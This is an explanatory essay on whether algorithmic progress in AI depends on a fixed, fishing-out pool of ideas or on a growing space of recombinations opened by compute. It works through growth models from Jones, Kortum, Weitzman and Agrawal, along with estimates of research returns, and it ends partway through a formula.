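# Do AI algorithms draw on a fixed pool of ideas or on a growing space opened by compute?

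## Measuring progress in AI algorithms

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is improvement that does not come from using more computing power, or compute. It covers better architectures (network designs), training methods and data. Since the early 2010s, algorithms have improved while compute has grown enormously, and the two together produced the language models of the 2020s. It is an open question whether algorithms would keep improving if compute stopped growing. The answer matters for forecasts of how fast AI could improve once AI systems do most AI research, and for anyone who hopes to slow the field by limiting chips.

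Researchers may be drawing down a fixed stock of possible improvements or making new ideas out of old ones, and in either case they may need more and more compute. The historical record alone is not enough to distinguish these possibilities, because nearly all of it comes from years when compute was growing several-fold annually.

### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

A developer trains a language model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts text well. Loss measures how badly the model predicts, so lower is better. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model that people will use, and increasing it lowers the loss in a fairly regular way. An algorithmic improvement lets a developer reach the same loss with fewer operations.

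The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which an older method would need more training compute to match it. Say that the older method needs 3 × 10²⁴ operations to reach some loss and the new method gets there with 10²⁴, a third as many. The compute-equivalent gain is 3. The developer need not pocket the saving, though. With the full 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the new method yields a model that the older one could have matched only with 9 × 10²⁴. That last figure is the run's effective compute: training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, with the efficiency of the older method set to 1. (The sum assumes that the gain is still 3 in the larger run, whereas some gains seem to grow with scale.)

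Growth rates multiply in the same way. If training compute quadruples in a year while algorithmic efficiency triples, effective compute rises twelvefold. If training compute stayed constant, effective compute would still triple if efficiency kept tripling, but whether it would is disputed.

Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to reach the loss of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 by a factor of 700, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). This is a reduction of about 2.5-fold a year.

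Some gains are less useful than they look. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a review by the research group Epoch AI that uses the term "software progress" for algorithmic progress, discusses distillation, which means training a small model with the help of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, for 3% of the training compute, a compute-equivalent gain of more than thirtyfold. But the usual accounts leave out the compute needed to train BERT first. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce a known level of capability, but it does not let a developer with a fixed amount of compute reach a higher level, which is what would matter if compute stopped growing.

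### Three kinds of compute freeze

Most of a developer's research compute is experiment compute, which is used to test ideas rather than to train the models it releases. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and experiments took the other 90%. Estimates for Chinese companies and for the open OLMo 3 models show similar ratios. Developers also need compute for inference, or running finished models, for customers and increasingly for their own research.

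Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that the total stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. The November 2026 entries in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* report that compute capacity most recently grew 2.6-fold a year and Anthropic's spending on compute fourfold.

A freeze could stop any one of these quantities from growing without affecting the others. If the training compute of any single model were capped, laboratories could still buy chips and run more experiments below the cap, but nobody could test an idea above it. If experiment compute stopped growing instead, the largest models could keep growing, but researchers would have to choose their tests within a constant budget. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) treats experiment compute as the only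 input to algorithmic progress, so in its model a halt in the growth of experiment compute would affect algorithmic progress, but a cap on any single model's training compute would not.

Even if the total stock of chips stopped growing, the existing chips would keep running. They would perform the same number of operations every year, so the total number of completed experiments would still grow, but linearly rather than exponentially. Owners could also move chips from one use to another. A developer that divided its compute as OpenAI did in 2024 could make its final training run up to ten times larger by giving up experiments altogether, though it could do this only once.

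### How fast algorithms have improved

The standard historical estimate is about threefold a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), gathered more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on two collections of text, WikiText and Penn Treebank, and worked out how much less compute later models needed for the same performance. They started from a scaling law, an empirical formula for the loss *L*:

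*L* = *E* + *a*/*N*^α + *b*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training text, *E* is a floor that no model can go below, and the remaining letters are constants. To account for algorithms, they multiplied *N* and *D* by factors that grow exponentially with the calendar year, as though one parameter in 2020 were equivalent to several in 2015, and fitted the growth rates to the data. Training takes roughly 6*ND* operations, so adding the two growth rates gives the growth rate of effective compute from algorithms alone. They estimated that the compute required for a given performance halved about every 8 months, a factor of 2^(12/8), or 2.8, each year. The 90% confidence interval runs from 2 to 22 months, or from 64-fold down to 1.5-fold a year.

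Compounded from 2014 to 2023, the central rate gives a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms, while physical compute grew roughly a millionfold. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues are themselves wary of the 22,000-fold figure because they observed no gain even half that large in their data.

Their figure covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions or to reason at length before it answers. To include more of the process, Whitfill and colleagues replaced loss with the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it completes with 50% reliability, measured by how long the tasks take humans. The horizon had been doubling every seven months. Within two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ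 in size but hardly in method, a 1% increase in training compute was associated with an increase of about 0.45% in the horizon. Whitfill and colleagues used this relationship to calculate how fast effective compute must have grown, and they attributed to algorithms the part that growth in physical compute could not explain.

In round numbers, doubling every seven months is 3.3-fold growth a year, which at a slope of 0.45 requires a nearly fourteenfold rise in effective compute. A fourfold rise in training compute accounts for part of that, leaving a factor of about 3.4 for algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues' actual fit gave 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37.

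Any error in the slope directly affects a residual of this kind. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined models' scores on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, to place them on a common scale of capability, and took their slopes from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. The slope from LLaMA 2 implies fourfold progress a year, the slope from LLaMA 3.1 twentyfold, and the average of all three generations about sixfold. They add that at constant training compute, algorithms alone could still raise capability by about 0.3 points a year, against 0.55 for the frontier as a whole. But the 0.3 comes from years when compute was growing, so it would hold at constant compute only if the supply of ideas held up too.

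In the Epoch AI review, Anson Ho considers these and other estimates and guesses that algorithmic progress across all training, including post-training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. This best guess is a personal judgement based on a scattered literature, and Ho concedes that it might change from one day to the next.

The threefold and tenfold estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Loss on old collections of text misses what post-training adds, and early reasoning models alone brought a roughly tenfold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics tests. Developers also tune their models to popular benchmarks, which may make progress look faster than it is elsewhere. The rest of the gap comes from limited evidence. Outsiders often do not know how much compute a model took to train, so a trend may be based on only a few data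 points. GPT-5, for instance, came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that fivefold monthly gain would be 5¹², or some 240 million-fold. Statistical models avoid such implausible results but rely on strong assumptions. The one behind the threefold figure assumes that every laboratory has equally good algorithms at any given time, and Parker Whitfill has argued that growth in algorithmic quality could be as much as nine times slower without that assumption.

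Another doubt is whether these rates measure ideas at all. The Epoch AI review tentatively attributes most of the gain to better data, much of which developers buy. One supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over a billion dollars. A laboratory that pays experts to write more training examples improves its algorithmic efficiency by the usual definition, although those examples are ideas only in a loose sense.

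The price of running a model that reaches a given score has fallen even faster, thirteenfold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. These prices fall partly for reasons unrelated to algorithms. Chips get cheaper, and competition soon removes the premium a seller can charge for a new capability.

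In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove the effects of competition and falling hardware prices by looking only at open models and dividing by the fall in hardware prices. The remaining improvement was about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this figure with a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Even the fall in price depends heavily on how it is measured. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found that posted prices, adjusted for quality, fell by only about a factor of two a year, and that the price of a completed task had stopped falling. Reasoning models process more text per task, which cancels out what buyers save on each unit of text.

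### A fixed pool or a growing space

On one view, the possible improvements to AI form a fixed pool, and researchers find the easy ones first. Each further improvement then takes more work, a decline in research productivity that economists call fishing out. Steady progress therefore requires ever more researchers, experiments and chips to run them on. If this view is right, algorithms have improved threefold a year because that effort has kept growing. If effort stayed constant, progress would gradually slow, though it might never stop.

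On the other view, researchers make new ideas by combining existing ones, and each success becomes an ingredient for the next. For example, one researcher combines a good network design with a good method of learning by trial and error, and another combines the result with a third idea. Possible combinations multiply much faster than ingredients, so the pool grows as researchers draw on it, and progress is limited by their capacity to test ideas. A freeze on compute might then do little harm for years, because the untried combinations would already outnumber anything researchers could test. It might also do more harm than in a fixed pool, if the promising combinations work only in models larger than the freeze allows. In that case, the growth of compute was making new ideas available all along, and a steady threefold improvement a year, recorded while compute was growing, would look the same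 either way.

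## A fixed pool of ideas that gets harder to search

Economists had a formula for ideas that get harder to find long before anyone applied it to AI. Charles Jones (1995) proposed it in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* to describe the productivity of a whole economy, and forecasters now use it for algorithms:

(d*A*/d*t*)/*A* = *θ* × *A*^(−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, so the left side is its proportional growth rate. *E* is research effort per year, which one might count in researchers, dollars or experiments. *θ* is a constant that sets the overall pace.

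The exponent *λ* describes how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because some of them duplicate each other's work. Economists call this "stepping on toes". *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites a meta-analysis that found the effect fairly strong.

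The exponent *β* describes how much harder research becomes as efficiency rises. If *β* is 1, every doubling of *A* halves the growth rate that a given research effort produces. If *β* is 0, research gets no harder and a team of constant size can sustain exponential growth indefinitely, as in Paul Romer's 1990 growth model. In the fixed-pool model, *β* must be above zero.

### The return to research

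Suppose that efficiency grows at a steady rate *g_A* while effort grows at a steady rate *g_E*. The left side of Jones's law is then constant, so the right side must be constant too. But *A*^(−*β*) shrinks at the rate *βg_A*, and *E*^*λ* grows at the rate *λg_E*. The product stays constant only if these rates cancel:

*λg_E* = *βg_A*, and therefore *r* = *λ*/*β* = *g_A*/*g_E*

The ratio *r* is the return to research: the percentage gain in efficiency that a one percent rise in cumulative research effort brings in the long run. Cumulative effort comes in because the law has an exact solution, in which *A*^*β* rises in proportion to the sum of *E*^*λ* over time. With *λ* = 1 that sum is simply all the effort ever made, and doubling it eventually multiplies efficiency by 2^*r*. Turned round, an *r* of 0.5 means that doubling efficiency takes four times the cumulative effort. At *r* = 1 it takes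 twice the effort, and at *r* = 3 only 26% more. (The value 1 also matters for whether AI systems that do research could speed up their own progress without more chips.)

When *λ* is below 1, *r* describes the long run only while effort keeps growing exponentially. Suppose two fields both have an *r* of 1, the first with *λ* = *β* = 1 and the second with *λ* = *β* = 0.5. While effort grows exponentially, both settle at the same growth rate. If effort then stays constant, efficiency eventually grows in proportion to time in the first field and to the square of time in the second. Predicting growth after research budgets stop growing therefore requires *β* itself, not just the ratio.

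### Search as repeated draws

Jones's law describes a slowdown without explaining it. Samuel Kortum offered an explanation in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997). In his model, each research attempt is like a draw from an urn of possible techniques whose contents never change, and a draw is useful only if it beats the best technique found so far.

Suppose the chance of drawing a technique with efficiency above *x* is *x*^(−*k*), for any *x* above 1. This is a Pareto distribution, and the exponent *k* determines how quickly techniques become rarer as efficiency rises. At *k* = 2, one draw in a hundred exceeds 10 and one in ten thousand exceeds 100. Among *N* draws, the expected number above *x* is *N* × *x*^(−*k*). The best draw has an efficiency of roughly *N*^(1/*k*), the value of *x* at which this expected number equals one.

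Efficiency after *N* draws is therefore about *N*^(1/*k*), and its growth rate is 1/*k* times the growth rate of *N*. If researchers make *E* draws a year, *N* grows at the rate *E*/*N*, and *N* is the same as *A*^*k*. Putting these together gives

(d*A*/d*t*)/*A* = (1/*k*) × *A*^(−*k*) × *E*

which is Jones's law with *θ* = 1/*k*, *β* = *k* and *λ* = 1. The return to research is *r* = 1/*k*. If parallel teams sometimes draw the same technique, distinct draws rise more slowly than effort, *λ* drops below 1 and *r* becomes *λ*/*k*.

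With *k* = 2, the best of 100 draws has an efficiency of about 10. Reaching 20 takes 400 draws in total, 40 takes 1,600 and 80 takes 6,400. A laboratory that makes 100 draws a year would reach 10 after one year, then need three more years to reach 20, another 12 to reach 40 and another 48 to reach 80. To double its efficiency every year, it would have to quadruple its total draws every year. To match the threefold annual progress of language models, it would have to increase them ninefold every year.

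In this model, successes get rarer but not smaller. After *N* draws, the chance that the next one sets a record is 1 in *N* + 1, as it is for any unchanging distribution. The Pareto tail keeps the average proportional gain constant, so at *k* = 2 a new record is on average twice as good as the old one, however good the old one was. With a thinner tail, the proportional gains shrink too, and that case is important for the recombination of ideas.

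A fixed pool of ideas can be infinite. If techniques follow a Pareto distribution, there is no best one, so progress slows but never stops. Some real pools have a ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level code that runs a model's arithmetic on its chips. If kernels are 50% efficient, nobody can improve them by more than a factor of two. AI as a whole may be far from its ceiling. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations between birth and productive adulthood. The largest AI models of the time took nearly 10²⁶ to train. By that comparison, the brain learns about a hundred times as efficiently as those models, although the comparison leaves out whatever evolution had built into the brain beforehand.

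How quickly good ideas run out may also depend on who is searching. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test by METR in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors could still find speedups at an estimated $2,500 for each 1%. The agents' results come from a single run, so the numbers are uncertain. Still, both groups were searching the same pool, and the agents' slowdown doesn't show that no improvements were left.

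### Falling research productivity

If research is a search of this kind, a given number of researchers should produce less and less growth. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) looks for this pattern across industries, products and firms. The researchers defined research productivity as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, and found that it fell sharply nearly everywhere while research effort rose. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of computer chip density about every two years. Sustaining that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), an article on the working paper, puts the decline in semiconductor research productivity at about 6.8% a year, which compounds to eighteenfold in a little over 40 years.

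This is one of the highest returns to research on record, even though it sounds like a nearly exhausted pool. Over 42 years, a doubling every two years makes 21 doublings, or a two-million-fold gain in density. An eighteenfold rise in effort is about 4.2 doublings. Dividing 21 by 4.2 gives an *r* of about 5, and with *λ* = 1 a *β* of only 0.2. Eth and Davidson quote a similar number for AI chips, using a different measure. Between 2006 and 2022, the cost of computing halved about five times for each doubling of cumulative research spending.

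Bloom and colleagues' estimate of *β* is much higher for the American economy as a whole, at about 3.1 if *λ* is 1, which makes *r* about 0.32. The output measure here is total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but doubling productivity would take nearly nine times the effort, whereas chipmakers could double density with 15% more. Ideas get harder to find whenever *β* is positive, so knowing that they do is not enough to determine *r*.

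A positive *β* also doesn't show that the pool is fixed. Past ideas can make new ones easier to find as well as harder. For example, engineers design new chips with software that runs on old ones. *β* is the effect of fishing out minus this help. A *β* of 1 could come from fishing out worth 3 and help worth 2, or from fishing out worth 1 and no help. Research productivity falls equally in both cases, but in the first, researchers are adding a great deal to what later researchers can find.

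Research effort may also have been measured badly. For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues divided spending on intellectual property by the earnings of men with at least four years of college, but graduates in 1949 were quite different from graduates in 2015. The researchers who join a growing field may also be less productive than those already in it, an argument that Erdil and colleagues take from Ekerdt and Wu. If so, effective effort grew more slowly than the measured series, and ideas did not get as much harder to find as Bloom and colleagues estimated. Bloom and colleagues knew that effort was hard to measure. They wanted to include the falling price of light, but left it out because they could not construct a series for all the research that contributed to it, which included work on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

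Erdil and colleagues also tested whether the American data show that research effort matters at all. They fitted a version of Jones's law with random fluctuations to data from 1948 to 2014, and got an *r* of about 0.25, close to the original. Yet they could not statistically reject a *λ* of zero (*p* = 0.13), which would mean that productivity grew independently of the research series. Effort and productivity rose together so closely, with a correlation of 0.974, that for estimating *λ* and *β* separately, the 67 years of data are equivalent to about three independent observations. Research may still drive productivity, as most people believe, but the evidence has to come from somewhere other than these two series.

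### Estimates for software

Computer chess offers better data. Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, has a public record of its strength and testing. When a developer proposes a change, a network of computers tests it before it is added. Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by the number of tests per day. They converted gains in strength into savings in computing time, treating about 99 points of Elo, the standard chess rating, as equivalent to doubling the computing time. They had 255 measurements of efficiency between 2013 and 2024.

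They could estimate the two exponents separately because testing and efficiency did not rise in lockstep. The estimates were about 0.39 for *λ* and 0.48 for *β*. At these values, doubling the daily tests sped up progress by about 31%, while each doubling of efficiency slowed it by 28%. The return to research was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so a value of 1 or slightly more remains possible. This time the effect of effort was statistically significant (*p* = 0.004).

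The chess data also show that dividing one growth rate by the other can give a misleading estimate of *r*. Efficiency grew 55% a year and testing 23%, a ratio of 2.4, which is nearly three times the fitted *r*. The ratio equals *r* only once growth has settled at its long-run rate, which takes many years with exponents this small. At the fitted *r*, 23% annual growth in testing would eventually sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. Part of the 55% came from one big jump in 2020, when Stockfish began using a small neural network to evaluate positions.

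The estimate could partly reflect progress causing effort, because volunteers and developers may test more when they expect the work to pay off. It also measures effort in tests, which are mostly computation, so for AI an *r* of 0.83 would be closer to a return on experiments than to a return on thinking.

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over a number of years. They measured effort by counting the distinct authors publishing on the topic. They started from a deliberately vague prior for *r*, with a median of 1 and a 90% range from 0.03 to 37.5, and updated it on that single observation.

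| Field | Period | Growth in efficiency | Central estimate of *r* | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 2013–2024 | 55% a year | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | doubling every 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | doubling every 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | doubling every 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
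| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | doubling every 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The ranges in the last four rows are 90% intervals. Only the interval for SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions, lies entirely above 1, and its growth figure has the weakest support. That figure combines the two-year doubling time of Moore's law with a remark in another paper's abstract that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. The reinforcement learning figure, for systems that learn by trial and error, measures savings of training data rather than of compute. With one observation per field, nobody can check whether Jones's law fits. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a companion article to the paper, therefore gives more weight to chess than to the other fields.

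The high estimates look odd in Kortum's model. With *λ* = 1, an *r* above 1 means a *k* below 1, and a Pareto distribution with a tail that fat has an infinite mean. Taken literally, the SAT estimate means that doubling the number of draws makes the best technique 11 times better. Some pools may have tails that fat, but it seems at least as likely that something besides the counted effort contributed, such as faster computers or ideas from neighbouring fields, or that the pool was growing.

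Eth and Davidson reach a higher range for AI by adjusting the computer vision estimate for what it leaves out. They define *r* as the number of times AI software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research, and they count any improvement that raises the useful output of AI systems, not just savings in training compute. Fine-tuning and other enhancements after training multiply the gains from better training algorithms, which might raise *r* by up to a factor of two. Entirely new capabilities might double it again. They also consider algorithms in general, where the median class improved by 28% a year on large problems while the numbers of American programmers and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, which gives an *r* of around 4. They advise particular caution about that figure, and their best guess for AI is 1 to 4. Most of the difference between this range and the chess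 estimate comes from the adjustments, which are judgements about how much the data leave out.

The newest calibration for language models is simpler. Cunningham and colleagues set the growth of algorithmic efficiency at threefold a year, the historical estimate for pretraining. They set the growth of research effort at threefold a year too, because the staff and compute of leading laboratories had both grown at about that rate. So *r* is ln 3/ln 3, or 1.

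Small changes to the inputs change this number a lot. With the 2.5-fold annual gain that they report for reaching GPT-2's loss, *r* would be 0.83. With Anson Ho's guess of tenfold for all of training, it would be 2.1. If effort meant staff alone, and staff had doubled each year, the low end of the estimates, the tenfold guess would make it 3.3. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how they divide their spending between people, experiments and running AI models for research, so outsiders can't weight these inputs properly. The calculation also assumes steady growth, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months.

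### Why aggregate data cannot settle the matter

Suppose someone measured the growth of effort and efficiency exactly and found that both had tripled every year. A fixed pool with *k* = 1 would fit perfectly. Tripling the total number of draws makes the best technique three times as good, and each draw becomes less likely to succeed because it has to beat a better technique.

Suppose instead that the space of ideas is growing, and that the number of untried combinations rises a hundredfold each year. Researchers only triple their tests, so they try a shrinking share of the combinations. Each success improves efficiency by 10%, so about 12 successes a year triple it. If good combinations become rarer, and the hit rate falls to a third of its value each year, three times as many tests yield the same 12 successes and efficiency triples again. An economist with only the totals would calculate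 an *r* of 1 in both cases and conclude that ideas were getting harder to find, even though the growing space had more good ideas than ever.

A longer series of the same kind would not help distinguish a fixed pool from a growing space. As long as effort and efficiency both grow exponentially, the data can determine only the ratio of their growth rates. If the hit rate in the growing space depends only on how efficient algorithms already are, Jones's law describes both cases equally well, and both would respond identically even to a halt in research spending. They would behave differently only if the hit rate also depends on something else, such as how well researchers choose among the combinations or how much compute they have.

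Compute is the most worrying omission, because it has grown alongside everything else. To include it, we can multiply the right side of Jones's law by *T*^*μ*, where *T* is the training compute available to researchers and *μ* measures how much larger models help in finding or using new ideas. If *λ* and *μ* are both 0.5, *β* is 1, and effort and compute each triple every year, then efficiency also triples every year. An estimate that leaves out *T* would give an *r* of 1, although the true return to effort, *λ*/*β*, is only 0.5. If compute stopped growing while effort kept tripling, progress would eventually slow from threefold a year to about 1.7-fold.

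Epoch AI raises this possibility for software in general. Hardware and software have historically improved at similarly rapid rates, and one explanation is that better hardware lets researchers explore more complex ideas. Forethought lowers its best guess for *r* from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware is constant, to account for this possibility. The size of the cut is again a judgement, since it can't be derived from the growth rates Forethought started with. Evidence for it has to come from cases in which compute and effort changed separately, or from the histories of individual inventions.

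## New ideas from combinations of old ones

In Kortum's model, a successful draw yields a better technique but doesn't change the pool of ideas, so it doesn't help anyone find the next one. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, assumed instead that researchers make new ideas by combining old ones, and that each success becomes material for further combinations. He compared this to an agricultural research station, where breeders cross existing plant varieties and can then cross each good hybrid with all the others. Economists call this process recombinant growth.

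Weitzman also used Edison's light bulb as an example. Edison combined thousands of materials with the rest of the bulb before he found a filament that worked. Once the bulb existed, other people could combine it with a stand to make a desk lamp, or with a car to make headlights.

### Three rounds of combination

Each of *n* ideas can pair with *n* − 1 others, which gives *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs when each pair is counted once. Most are useless, so suppose that 1% work and that researchers test every pair once. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on models of innovation, starts such an example with 100 ideas. With each result rounded down, the example runs as follows.

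In the first round, 100 ideas make 4,950 pairs, 49 of them succeed, and the stock rises to 149. In the second round, 149 ideas make 11,026 pairs. Researchers have already tested 4,950 of these, so 6,076 remain. Of those, 60 succeed, and the stock rises to 209. In the third round, 209 ideas make 21,736 pairs, 10,710 of them new. Another 107 succeed, and the stock reaches 316.

So far the stock has grown by 49%, 40% and 51%. Over the next three rounds it grows by 89%, 214% and 840%, reaching 17,591 ideas. This is faster than exponential growth because the number of pairs rises with the square of the stock. Once there are many more than 200 ideas, a round that starts with *n* of them ends with about *n*²/200, so doubling the number at the start quadruples the number at the end.

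The explosion happens only if there are enough ideas to start with. At the same 1% success rate, 40 ideas make 780 pairs and seven successes. The next two rounds bring three successes and then one. That leaves 51 ideas and only 50 untested pairs, which yield half a success on average, and growth stops. For growth to explode, the starting number of ideas times the success rate must exceed about one half, which at 1% means about 50 ideas.

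### Testing as the limit

In the larger example, the sixth round has 1.6 million pairs to test and the seventh has 153 million. The essay sets the cost at $1 million a test. American GDP was $21 trillion in 2020, so testing every pair in the sixth round would take less than 8% of a year's GDP, and testing every pair in the seventh would take more than seven years of it.

From then on, researchers have a backlog of potential ideas to test that they will never clear, and the budget for testing limits growth. Weitzman's main result is that people run short of the capacity to turn potential ideas into usable ones long before they run short of potential ideas.

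In a simplified version of the model, the number of combinations drops out altogether. Suppose that each idea in use earns *y* dollars a year, that a share *s* of this income pays for tests, that a test costs *c* dollars, and that a fraction *p* of tests succeed. A stock of *n* ideas then pays for *syn*/*c* tests a year, which add *psyn*/*c* new ideas. Dividing by *n* gives

growth rate of the stock = *psy*/*c*

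If each idea earns $10 million a year, a tenth of that pays for one $1 million test a year. If 1% of tests succeed, the stock of ideas grows 1% a year. Halving the cost of a test would double the growth rate, but a backlog of untested ideas ten times as long would not change it. The essay compares this to an animal population with plenty of food, which grows at a constant rate because each animal has a fixed number of young.

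This result requires the research budget to grow along with the stock of ideas. Weitzman ensures this by assuming that a constant share of output always goes to research. *Endogenous Recombinant Growth* (Tsur and Zemel, 2006) lets the economy choose its research spending and finds that some economies then stagnate.

If the budget stays at 21 million tests a year, the example yields 210,000 successes every year. The stock grows linearly, so its percentage growth falls over time. Whether technology also slows down depends on how much each success improves efficiency. With a constant flow of successes, efficiency grows exponentially if each one improves it by the same percentage, but only linearly if each one adds the same fixed amount.

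The success rate also can't fall too quickly as the stock of ideas grows. Ideas that are themselves elaborate combinations may be harder to combine, and if the success rate halves whenever the stock doubles, a growing budget buys the same number of successes every year. The same happens if the cost of a test doubles whenever the stock does. In AI research, experiment compute is a large part of the testing budget. But better tools might help researchers find the combinations that work. In the cases Weitzman considered, growth can stop if combining gets harder or accelerate without limit if it gets easier.

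### Choosing what to test

Researchers don't pick combinations at random, and better choices raise the success rate. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2018), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, built this into the Jones model:

d*A*/d*t* = *b* × *L*^*λ* × (*Z*^*σ* − 1)/*σ*, where *Z* = 2^(*A*^*φ*)

*A* is the number of ideas in the world, *L* is the number of researchers, *b* is a constant, and *λ* adjusts for duplicated work, as before. Each researcher knows *A*^*φ* ideas, with *φ* between 0 and 1. At *φ* = 0.5, a researcher knows 10 ideas when the world has 100, but only 100 when it has 10,000. A researcher can include or leave out each known idea, so *Z* counts combinations of every size, not just pairs.

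The exponent *σ* describes how well researchers search this space. At *σ* = 1, discoveries rise almost in proportion to the number of combinations. As *σ* approaches zero, the fraction approaches the natural logarithm of *Z*, which is 0.69 × *A*^*φ*. Discoveries then rise only in proportion to the number of ideas that a researcher knows. With *φ* = 0.5, one researcher's yearly discoveries, in multiples of *b*, are:

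| Ideas in the world | Ideas one researcher knows | Possible combinations | Discoveries, *σ* near 0 | Discoveries, *σ* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,024 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 400 | 20 | about 10⁶ | 13.9 | 30 |
| 1,600 | 40 | about 10¹² | 27.7 | 150 |
| 10,000 | 100 | about 10³⁰ | 69.3 | 10,230 |

The world in the last row has a hundred times as many ideas as the world in the first. When *σ* is near zero, a researcher in the last world makes ten times as many discoveries as one in the first, so each researcher contributes only a tenth as much to the growth rate. When *σ* is 0.1, each researcher in the last world contributes ten times as much to the growth rate as one in the first.

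When *σ* is near zero, the equation becomes Jones's law with *β* = 1 − *φ*. A space of 10³⁰ combinations then behaves like a fixed pool that gets harder to search. In the long run, knowledge grows at *λ*/(1 − *φ*) times the growth rate of the number of researchers.

Agrawal and colleagues assume that *σ* does fall to zero as knowledge accumulates, because the number of combinations eventually becomes too large for any method of search. Someone who knows 266 ideas could form about 10⁸⁰ combinations, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. They also describe a kind of search that corresponds to *σ* = 0, in which a researcher starts from a combination that works and changes one element at a time. The researcher then has only as many variations to try as there are known ideas.

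This assumption largely determines how better prediction affects growth. Tools that predict which combinations will work, such as those the company Atomwise makes for drug molecules, raise *σ*. Discoveries come faster for a while, but *σ* then falls back towards zero and long-run growth is unchanged. Tools that help researchers find existing knowledge, such as search engines for scientific papers, raise *φ*, and their effect on growth lasts. With *λ* = 1 and 2% more researchers every year, an increase in *φ* from 0.5 to 0.6 raises long-run growth from 4% to 5%.

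Agrawal and colleagues point out that if *σ* stayed at any positive value, however small, growth would eventually accelerate without limit. They find the case where *σ* does not stay positive appealing because unbounded growth would break any reasonable growth model, but that is not evidence about how well people or machines can search.

Their assumption that *σ* approaches zero is also too weak for their conclusion, because *σ* must fall at least as fast as each researcher's knowledge grows. If a researcher's knowledge rises from 10 ideas to 100 while *σ* drops from 0.1 to 0.01, discoveries also rise from 10 to 100. If *σ* drops only to 0.05, discoveries rise to 620. Growth would still explode if *σ* kept halving with every tenfold increase in knowledge, even though *σ* would approach zero. The long-run value of better prediction therefore depends on how quickly prediction gets worse as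 the space grows, which the model doesn't specify.

Teamwork increases the number of discoveries only if *σ* is positive. Two researchers who each know ten different ideas can form about a million combinations together, but only about a thousand each alone. With *σ* at 0.1, they make 30 discoveries as a team and a total of 20 separately, but with *σ* near zero, they make about the same number either way.

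### Automation and distant ideas

AI could also change which combinations researchers attempt. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, place ideas in a network in which the distance *d* between two ideas measures how different they are. Distant ideas are harder to combine, but a successful combination of them is worth more. In the basic version of the model, the chance of success is e^(−*hd*/*P*), where *h* is a constant, and the payoff is *d*^*η*, with *η* between 0 and 1. The expected payoff is highest at *d* = *ηP*/*h*. The best distance is therefore proportional to *P*, which Bazzichi and colleagues call AI power:

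*P* = *m*^*q* × *α*^*κ* × (1 − *α*)^(1−*κ*)

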